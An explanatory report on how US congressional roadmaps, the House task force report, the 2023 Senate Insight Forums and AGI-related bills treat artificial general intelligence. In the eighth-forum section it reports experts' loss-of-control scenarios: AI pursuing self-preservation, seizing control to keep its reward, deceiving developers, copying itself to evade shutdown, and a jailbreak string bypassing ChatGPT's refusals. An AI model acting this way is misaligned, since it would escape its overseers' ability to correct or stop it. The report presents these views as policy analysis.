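# How US congressional AI roadmaps and task force reports treat artificial general intelligence

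## What these documents are and how to read them for AGI

Between 2023 and 2026, members of the US Congress and advisory bodies that Congress had created wrote a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this writing concerns existing uses, such as loan processing, crop monitoring and faked video. A smaller part concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. The two central documents, neither of which is a law, are a policy roadmap that four senators published in May 2024 and a report that a House task force published in December 2024. Hearing records, a commission's report, several bills and one section of a defence statute are also relevant. How much a statement about AGI matters depends a good deal on which of these documents it appears in.

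### What each kind of document can compel

A bill generally becomes law when the Senate and the House of Representatives pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. Most of the work on a bill happens earlier, in permanent committees that each cover a field, such as armed services, commerce or the judiciary. AI cuts across these fields. Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young gave that as a reason for working outside the committees when they formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024.

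A roadmap of this kind has no legal force, so committees are free not to act on it. The four senators wrote that they wanted to complement the committees' work, and they typically "encourage" the relevant committees to consider something. The roadmap did carry political weight, because Schumer was then majority leader and largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Schumer said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that individual committees would turn the roadmap into legislation.

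The House used a task force. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes how Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries appointed its 24 members, twelve from each party. The task force ended when it delivered its report, so it could not press for its recommendations afterwards. The paper treats the roadmap as a starting point for discussion and the House report as a starting point for policy in the next Congress. The two documents therefore differ in ambition, but neither has legal force.

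A commission is further removed from legislators, although some congressional commissions have "task force" in their titles. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists five defining features: Congress establishes the body, it is temporary, it advises or commemorates, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. It also generally operates independently of Congress, which rules out working groups inside the legislature. The commission that matters for AGI is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in October 2000. Under the commission's *Charter*, the leaders of both parties in both chambers choose three members each, for a total of twelve, and the commission must send Congress a report with recommendations by 1 December every year. The charter sets no end date, so the commission does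 not fit the "temporary" criterion well. Congress need not act on the report or even respond to it. Some critics charge that legislators create commissions to avoid blame for hard decisions, then ignore their recommendations. Because this commission's subject is trade and security relations with China, its reports will tend to treat AGI as a matter of rivalry with China.

GovInfo, the government's publishing service, describes a hearing in *Congressional Hearings* (2024) as a committee meeting, usually open to the public, at which members gather information and opinions on proposed legislation, investigate something or oversee an agency. The published record can include witnesses' written and oral statements, the questions and answers, and exhibits, according to Williams College's *How to Find U. S. Congressional Committee Hearings*. Jenkins Law Library's *Committee Hearings* gives a range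 of two months to two years between the meeting and publication. A hearing record is good evidence of what somebody told Congress but poor evidence of what Congress believed, since a witness's forecast of AGI enters the record whether or not any member finds it convincing. The nine AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard invited experts in autumn 2023, were separate from committee hearings. The four senators moderated the forums and designed them to run alongside the committees' hearings.

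A bill is a proposed law, and a single member can introduce one. Rounds alone introduced *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) on 31 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Armed Services the same day. The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on AGI. Many bills never get further than referral to a committee, and any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapses. In the House, several committees may share one bill. H.R. 8516 of 2026, whose official title is *To make certain improvements relating to artificial intelligence, and for other purposes*, went to Judiciary, Ways and Means, and Education and Workforce, among others, each for the parts within its field.

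The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is at an even earlier stage. It is formatted like a bill, including line numbers, but the spaces for the bill number and committee are blank. Sponsors release a discussion draft to invite comment, and they can change any of its wording. The draft indicates what two members were willing to publish in June 2026.

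Only a statute is legally binding, and the one that names AGI is Section 1535 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House agreed to the text by 312 votes to 112, the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out that members attach AI provisions to this act because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as having to pass every year. The section says the Secretary of Defense "shall" establish a steering committee by 1 April 2026, whereas the senators' roadmap uses "encourage". The duty falls only on the Pentagon, not on AI companies, and the section expires at the end of 2027.

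### AGI and the terms around it

There is no agreed definition of AGI, as the four senators noted in their roadmap, and the House task force devoted an appendix to the challenges of defining AI in general. Two published definitions of AGI show why the disagreement matters.

In Senate Bill 2604, Rounds defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), which covered the defence bill that December, quoted an IBM definition that requires such ability "across any task". A model that writes software, drafts contracts and reads X-rays better than most professionals, but cannot keep a project on course for three months, may well be AGI under Rounds's definition, but would not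 be under IBM's until it had no such weaknesses left.

The work required by Rounds's bill depends on how AGI is defined. Rounds wanted the steering committee to write a strategy for the Defense Department's adoption of AGI, with measurable goals and an account of the resources required, and to devise defences against an adversary's use of it. If the definition uses "most", and still more if it uses "potential", officials might have to include systems already on sale, or nearly so, in that strategy. If it uses "any", they would be writing about a hypothetical machine. The definition also affects forecasts. A witness who expects AGI within five years and a colleague who thinks it is decades away may agree completely about what the machines will be able to do, if one has "most" in mind and the other "any".

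*Superintelligence* and *frontier AI* are distinct from AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, so a system could be AGI on either definition above and still fall well short of it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever their level, so the term applies whether or not anybody ever builds AGI. Legislators who need a test that a court can apply tend to define the term by a measurable quantity. In their discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

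*Loss of control* is an event in which AI systems act in ways their operators did not intend and cannot stop. AGI is a level of ability, and a system might reach it without escaping control, or escape control while still well short of it. Loss of control is one of the two main sources of *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The other is misuse, in which a person does harm with a system that works as directed.

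### Five questions

The same five questions serve for every document on the list below. Senate Bill 2604 is short enough to try them out on.

1. *Does it name AGI or superhuman AI?* The bill does, in its title.

2. *Does it define it?* Again yes. A document that names AGI without defining it leaves the choice between "most" and "any" to whoever has to carry it out.

3. *Does it give a likelihood or a date?* Here some care is needed, because legislative texts are full of dates. Rounds's bill has one for setting up the committee, one for its report and one for its expiry. None of them is a date for AGI, and the bill offers no estimate of how likely AGI is. The steering committee was to study the "trajectory" and form its own view.

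4. *What does it assume about capability without saying so?* Every policy document takes something for granted about what AI can do now and will do later. To ask for a strategy for "adoption" of AGI is to assume that AGI would be something a department can acquire and put to use, much as it acquires aircraft. Rounds did ask for "ethical and policy guardrails", but nowhere did he ask the committee to examine whether people could control such a system. Omissions are harder to interpret. Authors may leave AGI out because they think it remote, because they could not agree on it, or because they regard it as another committee's business, and the text alone will often not settle which.

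5. *Does any recommendation depend on capability rising?* In Rounds's bill none does. The committee starts work on a calendar date and stops on another, whatever AI systems can do by then. The alternative is a rule with a trigger. Under a capabilities-based risk regime, the trigger is what a system can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A threshold of computing power, like the one in the discussion draft, is a stand-in for capability and an imperfect one, since developers learn to get more out of the same computation and a fixed number does not move when they do. Sectoral regulation, which leaves AI rules to the existing regulator of each field, has no such trigger built in: the medical regulator deals with medical AI, however able the underlying model becomes.

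The documents probably differ most on the last of these. Mentioning AGI is easy, but to write down what should change once systems reach a given level, a legislator needs some idea of that level and of what lies beyond it.

### Why counting the word is not enough

Counting mentions of "AGI" can be badly misleading, as the defence legislation shows. Section 1535 closely resembles Rounds's bill, with nearly the same committee membership and the same deadlines and expiry date. But the phrase "artificial general intelligence" occurs ten times in the operative section of the bill, counting the heading and the committee's name, and four times in the statute, which renames the body the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". A tally would wrongly suggest that Congress lost interest in AGI between July and December.

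The statute contains more than the bill did about governing very powerful systems, though it uses the term AGI less often. Its list of duties opens with one that the bill lacked, which is to formulate a policy for evaluating, governing and reducing the risks of systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The strategy must also now cover the ability of humans to override AI. However, the statute omits the bill's definition of AGI, while defining "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". That omission matters for the reasons given above, but in a count of mentions it would appear only as one fewer.

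A text can also plan for powerful systems without mentioning AGI. The Obernolte and Trahan draft defines twenty terms, and AGI is not among them. But its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a frontier model "evading control" of its developer or user, where the foreseeable result is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft also counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident. The two legislators had a fairly definite kind of system in mind when they wrote those clauses.

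Counting mentions of AGI can also overstate how much attention a document gives it, which is at least as common in political writing as understating it. A member can warn of AGI in an opening statement and then turn to workforce training, leaving a hearing record with a fair number of mentions but no plans for AGI. Counts also combine the words of members and witnesses, and they favour longer documents. The roadmap has 31 pages and the House report has 273. Searches can also return irrelevant results because "AGI" means adjusted gross income in American tax law. A search is a reasonable way to find passages, but someone then has to read them.

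### The documents by date

- 2023 and 2024: Senate hearing records on AI, and frameworks by individual senators on extreme risk
- 13 September to 6 December 2023: the nine AI Insight Forums, with participants' written statements
- 15 May 2024: the Senate roadmap
- 2024 (due by 1 December): annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission
- 17 December 2024: the report of the House task force
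- 31 July 2025: Senate Bill 2604
- 18 December 2025: the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, with Section 1535
- 21 April 2026 (date on the text): the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516
- 13 May 2026: the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 8800, as introduced
- 2 June 2026: the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

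## What experts told senators at the 2023 Insight Forums

When Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, he said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* lists the ten topics he promised, including "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". He and the other three senators held nine forums on six days between 13 September and 6 December. Senators had already had three educational briefings on AI, the last of which was a classified briefing for the whole chamber.

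### How the forums worked

The four senators moderated the forums and wanted the experts to challenge each other. They invited every other senator and relevant Senate staff, but not the public or the press.

Participants also sent the senators written statements in advance. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, explains that the organisers asked for up to five pages before the event. Schumer's office later put the statements online, describing them a little loosely as "made at the forum". They are good evidence of what each participant wanted on the record, but they contain almost nothing about how participants responded to each other.

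### Who took part

The Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the roadmap that came out of the forums, puts the number of experts at "more than 150". Its appendix lists 169 people filling 174 places. Miller and colleagues reported that only two people attended more than one session, but the appendix lists five: Alex Karp of Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation.

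The table sorts the participants by the position that the appendix gives for each.

| Type of participant | All nine forums | Inaugural forum | Eighth forum (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and AI laboratories | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Civil rights, consumer and other advocacy groups | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Think tanks and policy institutes | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Universities | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Unions | 15 | 3 | 1 |
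| Trade and professional associations | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Current and former officials and officers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Investors | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Organisations focused on catastrophic risk | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 169 | 31 | 17 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Andrew Ng is a well-known AI researcher, but he counts as an investor here because the appendix lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund. The first row includes non-profit laboratories and firms that mainly use AI rather than develop it, such as Mastercard and Spotify. Sixteen of the 65 people in that row worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

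The three people in the last row are Bourgon, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research on long-term risks. Three out of 169 is very few, but senators heard the worry more often than that suggests, because some of the academics and company scientists shared it.

### The inaugural forum and the specialist ones

The first and best-known forum was on 13 September. SiliconANGLE (2023) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among the attendees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the presidents of the AFL-CIO and the Writers Guild also attended. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only attendee with a university post. People from companies filled just over half the places (16 of 31), compared with about a third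 (50 of 143) at the eight later forums.

The conclusions were thin because there were so many attendees and the subject was so broad. Musk wanted a government agency to oversee AI, and SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that the consequences of AI going wrong are "severe". Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, agreed that Congress should engage with AI to support both innovation and safeguards. According to the roadmap, every attendee accepted that government had an important role in fostering innovation and setting guardrails. That position is broad enough for both a chief executive who wants subsidies and a civil rights lawyer who wants enforcement to accept. The roadmap's summary of the day covers jobs, national security, elections and health care, but does not cover AGI.

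The later forums had 15 to 21 participants each and covered narrower topics. Five of the 15 participants at the workforce forum were union officials, and the elections forum included Michigan's secretary of state and Utah's lieutenant governor. At the forum on high-impact uses, such as lending, housing and criminal justice, a number of participants insisted that the effects of AI were already happening, not hypothetical. Risk from very advanced AI could come up at any forum, and *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) made five policy recommendations to the October innovation forum, which the investor Marc Andreessen also attended. The organisers did not hold a session specifically on that risk until December.

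### The complaints, and the organisers' answer

In September 2023, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren both complained that the closed forums gave the heads of the largest technology companies a private audience with the Senate.

Schumer defended the first forum to reporters outside it, saying that the group had been diverse and that its members had "talked to each other unvarnished" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The roadmap repeats the point and adds that people with a stake in AI are "too often siloed from one another".

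Critics of the guest list were largely right about the first forum but much less so about the series. It is harder to judge whether closing the forums to the public helped. Executives might admit weaknesses in private that they would never admit on camera, and critics and chief executives might argue more usefully without an audience, but outsiders have little evidence to check this. A few participants published some of what they said. Meta put Zuckerberg's prepared opening remarks online, and Bourgon wrote that one of his central points at the forum on risk was that the old playbook would not work for the general AI systems to come. The public depends mostly on the senators and unnamed sources for accounts of the exchanges between participants.

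### The eighth forum: title, room and running order

The eighth forum, held on the morning of 6 December 2023, was originally titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Axios (2023) reported that title the day before, and several participants, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, used it on their written statements. *Alignment* here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The roadmap, published five months later, lists the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" but still uses the phrase "doomsday scenarios" in its summary of the discussion.

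The meeting was in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building, and The Hill gives its hours as 10:30 to 12:30. That left about seven minutes for each of the 17 experts, even if no senator spoke. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of the experts, but none from Ballantyne or Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown University.

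Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions. He said the aim was to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", without causing panic. His list of likely topics included the push to develop "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI", which people might see as a "digital god". This phrasing equates AGI with superintelligence. He also asked how many breakthroughs on the scale of ChatGPT still "stand between us and super-intelligent AI", assuming that more would be needed, and whether other countries would slow AGI development if the United States did.

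Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports, citing unnamed sources in the room, that Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe. His published opening statement does not contain the question, so the story depends on those sources. It is quite believable, since senators often depart from prepared texts. The roadmap gives no figures and notes only that participants "varied substantially" in their concern.

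Schumer said afterwards that some of the people he had expected to be worried about catastrophic risk were less alarmed than he had thought, Axios reported. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* also quotes him as telling reporters that the panel took a calmer approach. The written statements of Bengio, Bourgon and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell are far from calm. They may have been milder in person, or Schumer may have had other participants in mind, but it is hard to tell without a full public record of the discussion.

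### Those who thought AGI might come soon

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) defined AGI as autonomous systems that match or surpass people "in most or all knowledge work". He estimated that it would arrive in a few years to a few decades, and said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, gave the same range. He favored acting even if AGI was decades away, because he thought that the solutions would also take a long time to develop.

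Bengio described several ways in which people could lose control of AI. Somebody might deliberately tell a powerful system to make self-preservation its main goal. Developers might fail to instil the goals they want, since no one yet knows how to do so reliably. As evidence, he said researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer questions it was supposed to refuse. A system trained by reward might also come to treat the reward itself as the goal, and take over from its operators to keep the reward coming. People could also lose control more slowly, as organisations hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors are doing so. Bengio rejected the common suggestion that one could just unplug a dangerous machine, because it might have copied itself elsewhere by then, or its owners might be making too much money from it to want to.

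Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, used a stricter definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people "in every relevant dimension". He gave no date of his own but quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who would not have been surprised by something like AGI within a decade. Russell warned that such claims are hard to evaluate. He thought large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but that the other pieces were still unknown. Yet he wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than they had previously believed. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because it depends on whom Russell talks to. He argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

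Russell began his explanation of how people could lose control of AI with what he called the King Midas problem. A machine that pursues a fixed objective will pursue it even if its designers specified it badly, and an intelligent machine may deceive people or acquire resources in doing so. He thought language models made this problem worse. Developers train them to imitate human writing, so the models may pick up human goals, and no one can tell which ones.

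Bourgon was the most pessimistic. He reported that a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade and possibly within a few years, and he saw no reason for progress to stop there. In chess and other tasks, machines had quickly and permanently surpassed humans once researchers worked out how to automate the task at all. He expected the same for scientific research and for "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world". If developers built such systems with anything like current understanding, he thought the likely outcome was loss of control followed by human extinction. He conceded that present-day systems posed no such threat.

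Two AI companies sent scientists, who wrote more cautiously. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, represented Anthropic, which he co-founded. He never used the term AGI, but said that AI might have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting in the coming decade. As a reason to expect progress, he cited *scaling laws*, which several of Anthropic's founders had helped work out. These laws describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers had plenty of room to continue. This is a good argument that systems will improve, but it does not establish at what point they will match people, and Kaplan did not claim that it did. He noted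 that almost everyone who has called their own work one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, and acknowledged that making AI safe might turn out to be easy.

Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, wrote as head of OpenAI's preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risk. He discussed AGI mainly in terms of its benefits, including abundance and faster innovation, and promised to do the research that would make it safe. Although OpenAI had done more than any other company to put AGI on the Senate's agenda, he neither defined it nor said when it might come. The closest he came to discussing loss of control was "model autonomy", one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that his team was beginning to track.

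### Those who thought the worry misplaced

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, wrote that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He reasoned that three things would have to happen for AI to wipe out humanity within a century, and he estimated the probability of each. A leading system would have to go rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1 per cent), the other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 per cent), and the rogue system would have to acquire the means, such as access to nuclear weapons (less than 1 per cent). Multiplying these upper limits gives one chance in ten million.

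Ng presented this as an illustration of method and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. The most important is the first, the 0.1 per cent, which he justified by saying that today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. Bengio objected that a system can know what people want without reliably doing it, and that no one can yet guarantee that it will. If Bourgon is right and misalignment is the normal result of current methods, the first figure is close to 100 per cent, and the product rises to about one in ten thousand even with Ng's other two numbers unchanged. Those numbers would probably have to rise too, because the other leading systems would likely be misaligned as well and make poor guards. The calculation is still useful because it shows exactly where Ng and Bourgon disagree.

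Ng and Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, both suspected the motives or the effects of the alarm about AI. Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that people who predict the end of humanity offer little or no data, and that the fear itself was the danger. He argued that it would lead to licensing rules that large companies could handle but start-ups could not, and that it would help China catch up. Ng thought some big firms were stoking fear to "pull up the ladder". Large developers do have an interest in keeping out competitors, but investors in start-ups have the opposite interest, so pointing to motives does little to settle the dispute.

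Casado also wrongly claimed in his statement that the industry had "now solved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can explain. Kaplan, whose company was working on that problem, told the same forum that it was "very difficult", though he was optimistic about it. Russell described the inner workings of these systems as largely impossible to understand.

Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, raised a different kind of doubt. She directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. She accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible, but saw no empirical evidence that justified making it the main concern of policy. She argued that lawmakers who feared nuclear war had seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas predictions about AGI were "unprovable and unfalsifiable". Biased medical decisions and wrongful arrests, however,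 were already on record. Her disagreement with Russell was partly about terms. She described AGI as a "sentient superintelligence", whereas he had said in a footnote that sentience was irrelevant and that competence was the problem. Her argument about evidence stands under either description, but it is weaker against a very competent machine than a conscious one, because a very competent machine is closer to things that already exist.

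*Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023) was a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" to the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, yet her proposal took AGI more seriously than most. Because policymakers could not know which group of experts was right, she suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would agree on a definition of AGI, devise tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan whom to notify. This is perhaps the most practical idea in these statements for anybody unsure about AGI, because it does not commit anyone to a predicted arrival date. Its weakness is that companies would take part voluntarily, and the first to build AGI might well prefer not to disclose it.

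### What they asked Congress to do

Even the experts who were worried asked for different things. Bourgon wanted an international coalition whose members would refuse to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, with controls on advanced chips to enforce the ban. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they fully trained a dangerous system, and he wanted an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. Russell wanted developers to prove safety before release, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. Kaplan offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for later regulation. The policy required stricter precautions as models became more capable, and implied a temporary pause in training if the precautions fell behind. Mądry described OpenAI's internal plans but did not ask Congress to do anything.

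Haven wanted laws against current harms, with mandatory testing that would also reveal new dangers as they emerged. Ng wanted rules for applications, such as medical devices and lending software, but not for the underlying technology. He compared limiting model size to limiting the horsepower of electric motors, arguing that the same motor can drive a blender or help make a bioweapon. Bengio defended limits based on computing power as a rough proxy for danger, and said regulators would have to keep adjusting those limits.

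Ng's comparison works well for misuse, where a person decides what the motor is for, but less well for loss of control, because a motor can't form plans before someone puts it to use. The choice between regulating uses and regulating capabilities therefore depends partly on whether one believes loss of control is a real danger, and the experts had just given the senators opposing views on that.

The experts were closer on testing, which they could support without agreeing about the risk of extinction. Bourgon and Ng, who held opposite views on that risk, both suggested more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, to study dangerous capabilities. Haven, Kaplan and Mądry also favoured rigorous evaluation.

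In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. The last was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems". Ng is very unlikely to have meant to endorse that, since he had just written that he saw no plausible route to extinction. The roadmap's summary is more careful, recording the split and concluding that participants "mostly agreed" on the need for more research and collaboration. Neither Schumer's four points nor the summary mentions AGI by name.

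## The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. Recommendations take up 16 of the 31 pages, and lists of participants and summaries of the forums fill most of the rest. The four senators wrote that they were identifying "areas of consensus" that deserved bipartisan attention. The experts had disagreed about how near AGI was and whether it was dangerous, so a consensus document could include little about it except a request to investigate it.

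The roadmap names AGI but does not define it or give a date or probability for it. It is harder to tell what the roadmap assumes about AI capabilities, and whether any of its recommendations depend on those capabilities improving, because its boldest assumptions are in passages that never mention AGI.

### The two passages on AGI

Both passages are in the national security part. One is a single sentence, in which the senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring emerging technology and AI "developed by adversaries, including artificial general intelligence (AGI)". They encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen this "long-term monitoring". The senators presumably meant progress towards AGI, although the sentence literally implies that adversaries already have it.

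The sentence treats AGI as something that other countries might build, yet American companies were openly trying to build it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a research paper published in autumn 2023, during the forums, quotes OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive had attended the first forum. The closest the senators came to monitoring AGI at home was to suggest that committees explore the need for a centre where AI companies and the government would share information about risks, so a government that followed their advice exactly might learn more about AGI projects in China than in the United States.

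In the other passage, a bullet point, the senators recognised the "uncertainty and unknowns" around AGI and noted that there was no widespread agreement on its definition or on the "threshold by which it will officially be achieved". They therefore encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and develop an "appropriate policy framework" from that analysis.

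The roadmap leaves AGI entirely to the relevant committees. It does not name them, although the senators formed their group because AI falls under so many committees. It also sets no deadline and suggests no budget. The roadmap is more specific about other studies. It supports a report on laws that affect AI innovation by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. It also praises a bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with help from the National Academies, would track the jobs that automation destroys and creates. The roadmap could have proposed that any of these bodies study AGI.

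It is sensible to define AGI, then estimate its likelihood, and then legislate. But if each step has to wait for the one before it, a committee that cannot agree on a definition may never reach policy. Bengio had warned the senators against that kind of delay.

The senators left out several questions that the forums had raised, including whether companies should try to build AGI at all, what they should have to demonstrate first, and whether people could control the result. They did assume that AGI would carry some risk, since they asked about "the magnitude of the risks that AGI development would pose" and mentioned no benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark said it was good that the roadmap "recognizes the risks from AGI".

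The next bullet point, on using AI to manage space debris, is nearly as long as the one on AGI (78 words against 87). The senators were more definite about debris, referring to the "increasing threat" it poses to space systems. The list is not a ranking, and the item after that concerns AI's energy demand, so the order means little. Still, the roadmap devoted only about 130 words to AGI, some of them in a list of otherwise unrelated items.

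### Was the missing definition a reason to wait?

The senators were right that there was no agreed definition of AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* reports that some experts saw "sparks" of AGI in the latest language models, some claimed that such models already were AGI, and some expected AI to outperform people broadly within about a decade. *AGI*, a guide to definitions from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition that required systems usable in essentially "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. That definition came from work on international security, so the senators had some precedent for placing AGI under national security.

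Legislators can choose a definition of artificial general intelligence for a particular purpose even when experts disagree. Rounds, one of the roadmap's four authors, did so fourteen months later in Senate Bill 2604. The group could have offered a working definition in 2024 and invited the committees to improve it.

A committee could also write rules around specific abilities without defining AGI. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion of AGI whose participants thought definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or shape military outcomes. The senators had proposed a similar approach to AI risk in general two pages before the item on AGI, but they did not connect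 the two.

### Doomsday, catastrophe and control

The counts below cover the whole of the official Senate PDF, including the appendix.

| Term | Times | Where |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 6 | Recommendations on national security |
| General-purpose AI systems | 2 | Recommendations on the workforce and national security |
| Frontier AI models | 1 | Recommendations on national security |
| Doomsday scenarios | 2 | Introduction; summary of the eighth forum |
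| Catastrophic | 1 | Summary of the eighth forum |
| Existential | 1 | Summary of the eighth forum |
| Superintelligence, superhuman, loss of control, alignment | 0 | |

The introduction lists four kinds of risk that led the senators to form the group, the last being "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". The recommendations to committees do not use the words "doomsday", "catastrophic" or "existential", though all three appear in the appendix, in the summary of the forum on risk. The senators' one mention of frontier models is about stopping them from leaking classified information.

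The roadmap addresses misuse more directly than loss of control. Its national security section warns that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons, and its innovation section proposes funding work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It makes no comparable recommendation on loss of control. The closest are suggestions that committees consider the need for a "human in the loop" for some high-impact tasks and assess whether to put parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous weapons into law.

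### What the senators assumed AI would be able to do

The experts had proposed several bases for regulating AI, including the amount of computation behind a model and how people use it. The senators preferred to regulate by what a system can do, and asked committees to consider a "capabilities-based AI risk regime". This is probably their clearest choice between competing positions from the forums. They also wrote that models' capabilities "will change and grow over time", without indicating how far, and that the rules should allow for regular updates.

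The senators also expected that testing might not keep up. Where tests could not measure a capability directly, committees were to explore "proxy metrics" in the meantime. For example, if nobody had a reliable test of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, Congress could require extra precautions for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, then drop that threshold once a good test existed. Bengio had defended limits on computing power for much the same reason.

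The proposal is the roadmap's best answer to the fifth question, but the senators did not say which capabilities would count, who would measure them, or what a developer would have to do once a model had one. They also did not say that the regime would cover an AI system that could do most of what people can do, though such a system would be an obvious candidate.

The senators were just as tentative about testing before release. They asked committees for an "analytical framework" specifying when the law should require "pre-deployment evaluation", but did not propose a requirement themselves. In the meantime, they encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. Waiting until just before release to evaluate a system is reasonable if the danger is misuse by customers, but much less so if the system could deceive its developers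 or copy itself elsewhere during training. For this reason, Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training was complete.

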